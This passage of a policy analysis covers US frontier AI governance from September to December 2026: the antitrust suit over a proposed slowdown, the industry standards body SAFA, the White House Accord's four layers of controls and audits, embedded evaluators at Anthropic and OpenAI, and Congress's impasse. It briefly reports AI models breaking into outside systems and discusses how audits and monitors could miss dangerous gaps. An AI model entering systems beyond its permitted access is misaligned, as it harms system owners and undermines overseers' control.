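On September 18, three days after OpenAI confirmed the talks, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit is about the slowdown, not SAFA, but the plaintiffs could try to use the talks as evidence that the leaders were coordinating.

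The plaintiffs have a difficult case. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself make a conspiracy claim plausible. Asking the government for regulation is also generally lawful, even when competitors do it together. The plaintiffs' best argument is that Amodei proposed a slowdown on September 12 and the heads of rival companies then publicly supported it, which could look like an offer and its acceptance. They would still have to show that the companies agreed to do something and that the agreement harmed the plaintiffs as customers.

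A case filed in September would normally still be in its early stages in December, and there is no sign of a ruling yet. Even if a suit is weak, lawyers may advise companies to share less while it continues.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman is probably right about the functions SAFA is reported to have, since rivals in many industries write testing standards without a waiver. Amodei has the better case on pacing, because an effective agreement would restrict what each company could build.

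The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but the letter does not stop customers or competitors from suing. Only Congress could reliably protect the companies from a private suit like the one filed in September. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for a standards body that only wrote tests and certified auditors, but it would offer much less protection for an agreement to slow down.

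### Starting without the government

The practical case for SAFA is that the companies could start at once. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law, and the White House had told the companies to agree among themselves first. Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and a common one could be ready by 2028, when Illinois will begin requiring yearly audits.

The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis makes a different argument, that a federal regulator would not be independent. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he writes that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. A president could therefore dismiss an AI regulator who reached an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon gives that worry some practical basis. But the ruling would also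 apply to the SEC and the NRC, the regulators behind FINRA and INPO, so they have lost some of their independence too.

Gadinis points out that companies already have many of the necessary procedures. Microsoft has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive use since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Outsiders also do some testing, and in the spring of 2026 METR had a month's access to unreleased models at four companies. Gadinis argues that the industry still lacks a written standard and independent auditors who check that each company has met it.

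His precedent is accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board in 2009. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

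The example supports starting privately, but it also shows how much governments contributed. A regulator's refusal forced the club to reform, and national laws required companies to follow the standards. Getting to an independent board took 28 years, far too long for AI. Auditing, the other half of Gadinis's plan, had a worse history. American audit firms mostly reviewed one another until 2002, when Congress responded to the frauds at Enron and WorldCom by creating an oversight board under the SEC.

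Even without federal action, state law could give SAFA's standards some legal force and some of the public backing they lack. The standards could well count as the "industry-consensus best practices" that frameworks must address under California's SB 53, and a company that promised in its framework to meet them would be legally bound to do so. That would let three companies define part of what a state law means without a vote by any legislature.

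Critics of the plan doubt that companies will write strict rules for themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also spoke against it, according to Stan. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes answer concerns about risk by creating new institutions, which may not solve the problem. Until SAFA had published something, outsiders could not tell whether it would write useful tests or only hold meetings.

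Two rival proposals would have the government make these decisions instead. Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), government agencies would set hazard levels for AI within six months, each with required safeguards, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would have a regulator set standards with advice from industry, and no standard could fall below a level already set. Without such a rule, SAFA's members could agree to relax a standard that had become expensive, as companies can under their own safety frameworks.

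SAFA could also forestall a law, as Sacks believes the film industry's ratings did. If it did so while Meta and other developers stayed outside, the public would lose the chance of a law that bound every developer and be left with rules for a few companies, which could leave SAFA. The founders could reduce this risk by committing SAFA in its charter to accept a federal supervisor as soon as Congress or the president provided one. Reports on the plan through December mention no such clause.

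## September to December 2026: the White House Accord and the fate of the federal plans

On September 29, 2026, five days after the first detailed report on SAFA, President Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page agreement with six of their companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House listed as SpaceX in December. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but neither company signed.

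### The four commitments

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text. Each company agreed to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking or entering computer systems that nobody meant them to enter.
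2. **An internal team.** The company gives some of its own staff the authority to check that the controls work and that faults get fixed.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with any problems.

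The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

Trump published the agreement as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the signed document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) discusses the Joint Commitment for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Its date, signatories and four layers match the Accord's, so the two are the same agreement. Londono considers it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

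The Accord has no legal force. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a "statement of principles" with voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but set no date or condition.

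Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that the government announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people who misused AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers and has done so over broken privacy promises. If a signatory falsely told customers it had an independent auditor, the commission could in principle treat that as deception. The Accord might therefore have some indirect legal effect, but only if the commission chose to act.

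A more basic weakness is that each company decides what its controls are meant to achieve. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes this objection for Brookings, writing that the companies still determine how far their own oversight extends (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Suppose a company installs a filter intended to block nine out of ten requests for help with a biological weapon. If the filter did so, an auditor would have to report that it was operating as intended, even if the tenth request could lead to a catastrophe. This is closer to a procedural audit than a substantive one, although it goes a little beyond checking paperwork because the auditor has to find out whether the filter works.

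The internal team also depends on managers who listen to it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The Accord requires a company to "empower" its team, but nothing in the four layers would let the team stop a test or release that managers wanted.

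### Zuckerberg's draft

Mark Zuckerberg came up with the Accord, as Gold (2026) first reported for Semafor (*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*). The idea grew out of a conversation with Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft, and Huang helped gather support for it among the guests.

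Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Every source was anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But two newsrooms reached the same conclusion, and nobody in these reports gives a different account of who wrote the draft.

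Zuckerberg was writing for an administration that already disliked approval schemes. Two weeks before the lunch, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wanted to discipline AI companies through product liability instead. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

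On September 14, in a Bloomberg interview relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Sacks said companies should make their own products safe and slow down by themselves if they had to. He rejected Dario Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver and said the companies seemed to be bargaining over a basic duty. But he was open to standards for transparency and auditing, as long as the auditors were independent of the AI companies. The Accord fits that position closely, except that it has no transparency standard. After the signing, Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

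The Accord does not cover developers outside the six companies, including those in China. During Xi's visit, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *Read the deal*, an Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026). On the day of the lunch, Trump played down the value of doing more with China, asking "Why would I want to do anything?" when the United States was ahead.

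### What remained of the summer plans

In June and July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Demis Hassabis proposed rules that needed backing from a public authority. In August, Zuckerberg argued for self-regulation and early access for the government. The table compares these plans with the Accord.

| Subject | Summer plans | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: published by law | Internal controls, with no duty to publish them |
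| Outside checks | OpenAI and Google: a yearly audit, mainly procedural. Anthropic: an evaluator who judges the company's risk estimate | An assessment of whether controls work as intended; no set frequency |
| Directors | Meta: independent directors approve release criteria and review each model against them | An independent committee oversees the controls; no stated role in releases |
| Government access | OpenAI: tests by CAISI before release. Google and Meta: early access for officials | None |
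| Power to stop a release | Anthropic: an agency or court. Hassabis: a standards body, in its second stage | None |
| Public findings | OpenAI and Anthropic: required | None required |
| Shared standards | Google and Hassabis: an industry body under federal supervision | Regular meetings of the companies |
| Penalties | Anthropic: fines linked to revenue | None |
| State law | OpenAI: broadly preempted. Anthropic: preempted only by an equally strong federal law | Unaffected |

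The Accord most resembles Meta's position. It extends a weaker version of Meta's board arrangement to all six companies. Zuckerberg told reporters that the boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors". Meta's directors also approve the criteria for a release, a step the Accord does not require.

The outside audit is the main exception. Meta's August plan did not mention external audits, but the other three companies that published plans wanted outsiders to examine developers. Illinois had already written audits into law. Those three companies may have made the clause a condition of signing. It may also have come from the administration, since Sacks had endorsed independent audits two weeks earlier.

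The Accord, a short voluntary text, contains less than the companies' summer plans had in common. Every plan, even Meta's, gave the federal government some part in examining models, but the Accord gives it no access to them. The drafters may have thought this unnecessary because companies were already voluntarily giving models to CAISI and the June executive order had set up another voluntary test. However, a company could withdraw from both schemes and still comply fully with the Accord.

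The 2023 commitments to the Biden White House were also voluntary, but they included publishing reports and sharing information with governments. The Accord adds an outside auditor and a duty for directors.

In June, Anthropic had asked Congress for much more than the Accord it signed in September provides. Amodei called it only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", though the two men want different things to come next.

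### The deadlines of December 3

Trump had said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. In early October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The force began work that month with a 120-day clock and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). If the 120 days began in the first half of October, they will end by mid-February 2027.

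The signed text had no dates. Officials from the force met the six companies on December 3, and the White House then published a timetable (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

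The order of these steps is awkward. A company must hire its auditor up to a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. The directors' meeting and the standards are due on the same day, so the directors may meet before the standards are finished and have little to review beyond whether the company has formed a team and hired an auditor. The White House set no deadline for completing the assessments. If auditors work quickly, the Accord could still produce outside assessments a year or more before Illinois requires its first audits in 2028.

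The companies will apparently write the standards themselves. The White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" and names no outside author. It does not give the task force the power to approve or reject the standards. The signatories could agree on a shared text at their regular meetings, or three of them could adopt whatever SAFA produces, but each could also write its own. In that case there would be six different minimums, and a company with weak standards would find it easiest to comply.

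The statement also includes no duty to publish the standards. Outsiders could confirm that a company had met the January deadline only if the company or the government showed them the document.

The companies still have a reason to meet the dates. In June the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, and a company that embarrassed the White House by missing a public deadline might fear similar treatment. That fear would give the Accord some practical force. But compliance would then mean keeping officials satisfied, because no published rule sets out the consequences of falling short.

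### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had given outsiders access before the White House set a deadline. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. The company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

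Amodei had committed Anthropic to such an arrangement on September 12, more than two weeks before the Accord, so the Accord cannot have caused it. In mid-November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. OpenAI may have been responding to the Accord, to Amodei's challenge to other developers or to the incidents involving its own models.

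| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Each publishes independently |
| Company's control over reports | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |

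Anthropic likens the METR staff to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is partly right, because someone on site every day can notice things that a company would not put in a report. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away because their authority comes from law. METR can also publish what it finds, while bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, so the public may learn more from METR even though its arrangement is weaker.

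How much readers learn depends on the redactions. Some protect real secrets, but a company also has a commercial reason to call an embarrassing figure confidential, and readers cannot judge a redaction if they don't know it was made. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report earlier in the year, it was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something.

Delaying a report matters most around a model's release. If OpenAI asked an assessor to hold back a critical report for six weeks and released the model after three, customers would use the model for three weeks before they could read the criticism. The assessor could refuse, but might worry about losing access next time.

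METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their practices as few outsiders could, although confidentiality will limit what it can pass on. The overlap also shows how few organisations can do this work. When six companies all need an auditor within four weeks, some may have to choose between a specialist evaluator that is already busy and a general audit firm with less experience of frontier models.

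Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, wrote in November that the Accord contained a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but her question is fair. Illinois law sets requirements for an auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, while the Accord requires only that the auditor be "independent" and does not define the word.

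The Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably name METR or another assessor already on site and meet the December deadline with little extra work. The assessor's remit would have to include the company's controls as well as its models.

### Congress at an impasse

The federal blueprints needed a law, and Congress had not passed one by early December. The nearest candidate was the Great American AI Act, the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Like OpenAI's blueprint, it relies on CAISI, and OpenAI had welcomed much of it in July.

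OpenAI's text and the draft appeared at about the same time in June, so their dates are not evidence that OpenAI's text shaped the draft. Either side could have influenced the other in private conversations. The two could also overlap because CAISI was already the government's office for testing frontier models, and so an obvious choice for anyone writing a federal plan.

A Senate bill proposed compulsory federal testing more than eight months before OpenAI endorsed the idea in its blueprint. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it would create a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems and would oblige developers to take part. OpenAI's blueprint moved the work to the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits,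 and left the decision on release to the developer. When Trump signed his voluntary order in June, Hawley said he would go further and make reporting and monitoring mandatory.

Neither text had good prospects in the autumn. Duball wrote on September 30 that Trump still opposed federal legislation, although his administration had earlier backed a light national framework that would displace state laws. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Johnson told reporters that an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by the technology and that consensus was "elusive". Obernolte had co-chaired the task force that wrote the report.

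As speaker, Johnson largely controlled which bills reached a vote in the House. He had taken part in the conversation that led to the Accord and stood beside Trump to announce it. His involvement suggests that the House leadership was in no hurry to replace the Accord with a law, though it does not prove that he preferred the Accord to one.

Time was also short, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Obernolte, Trahan, Hawley and Blumenthal would all have to start again in the new Congress, three to four weeks before the Accord's January deadline.

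Microsoft had stayed out of the Accord. In December 2026, its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with public officials keeping authority over the requirements. It also called for a debate about whether the law should prohibit the most dangerous capabilities. These proposals continue Microsoft's position from 2023, when it proposed licensing developers. The paper goes further than OpenAI's blueprint in discussing legal limits on what developers may build, although compulsory testing could still leave a developer free to release a model that did badly.

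Critics outside the industry wanted binding rules too. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Developers can be held liable without a new frontier AI law from Congress. A class action over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer access law. The Accord could matter in such cases because a signatory that never hired an auditor would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

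### Who influenced the outcome

The Accord is more direct evidence of company influence than the state laws were. Anthropic's letter on California's SB 1047 changed a bill that a legislator had written, but several sources say that Zuckerberg, the head of a regulated company, wrote the first draft of what the president signed.

The Accord is a voluntary promise, however, and its main effect on lawmaking may be to reduce demand for a law. Zuckerberg's influence here is hard to separate from Trump's own preference. On the morning of the lunch, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. White House plans for a standards body had already stalled, and Sacks had spent weeks arguing against government approval. Trump might well have accepted some voluntary text no matter who drafted it. Zuckerberg probably contributed by settling the Accord's contents and getting rival companies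 to sign it within about a week.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had much less success with their own plans. They had published detailed proposals, two of them for powers or tests that would bind every frontier developer, but by December the federal government had adopted none of them. The company that wanted the least regulation came closest to getting what it wanted. This is consistent with what happened in California, where industry removed requirements more easily than anyone added them. It is also a reason not to treat the frontier developers as a single lobby.

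The blueprints may still influence a later law. California's legislature made safety frameworks a legal duty partly because the leading developers already had them, and a future Congress could do the same with the four layers. Legislators looking for a minimum that companies had already accepted would probably start with the standards due on January 31.
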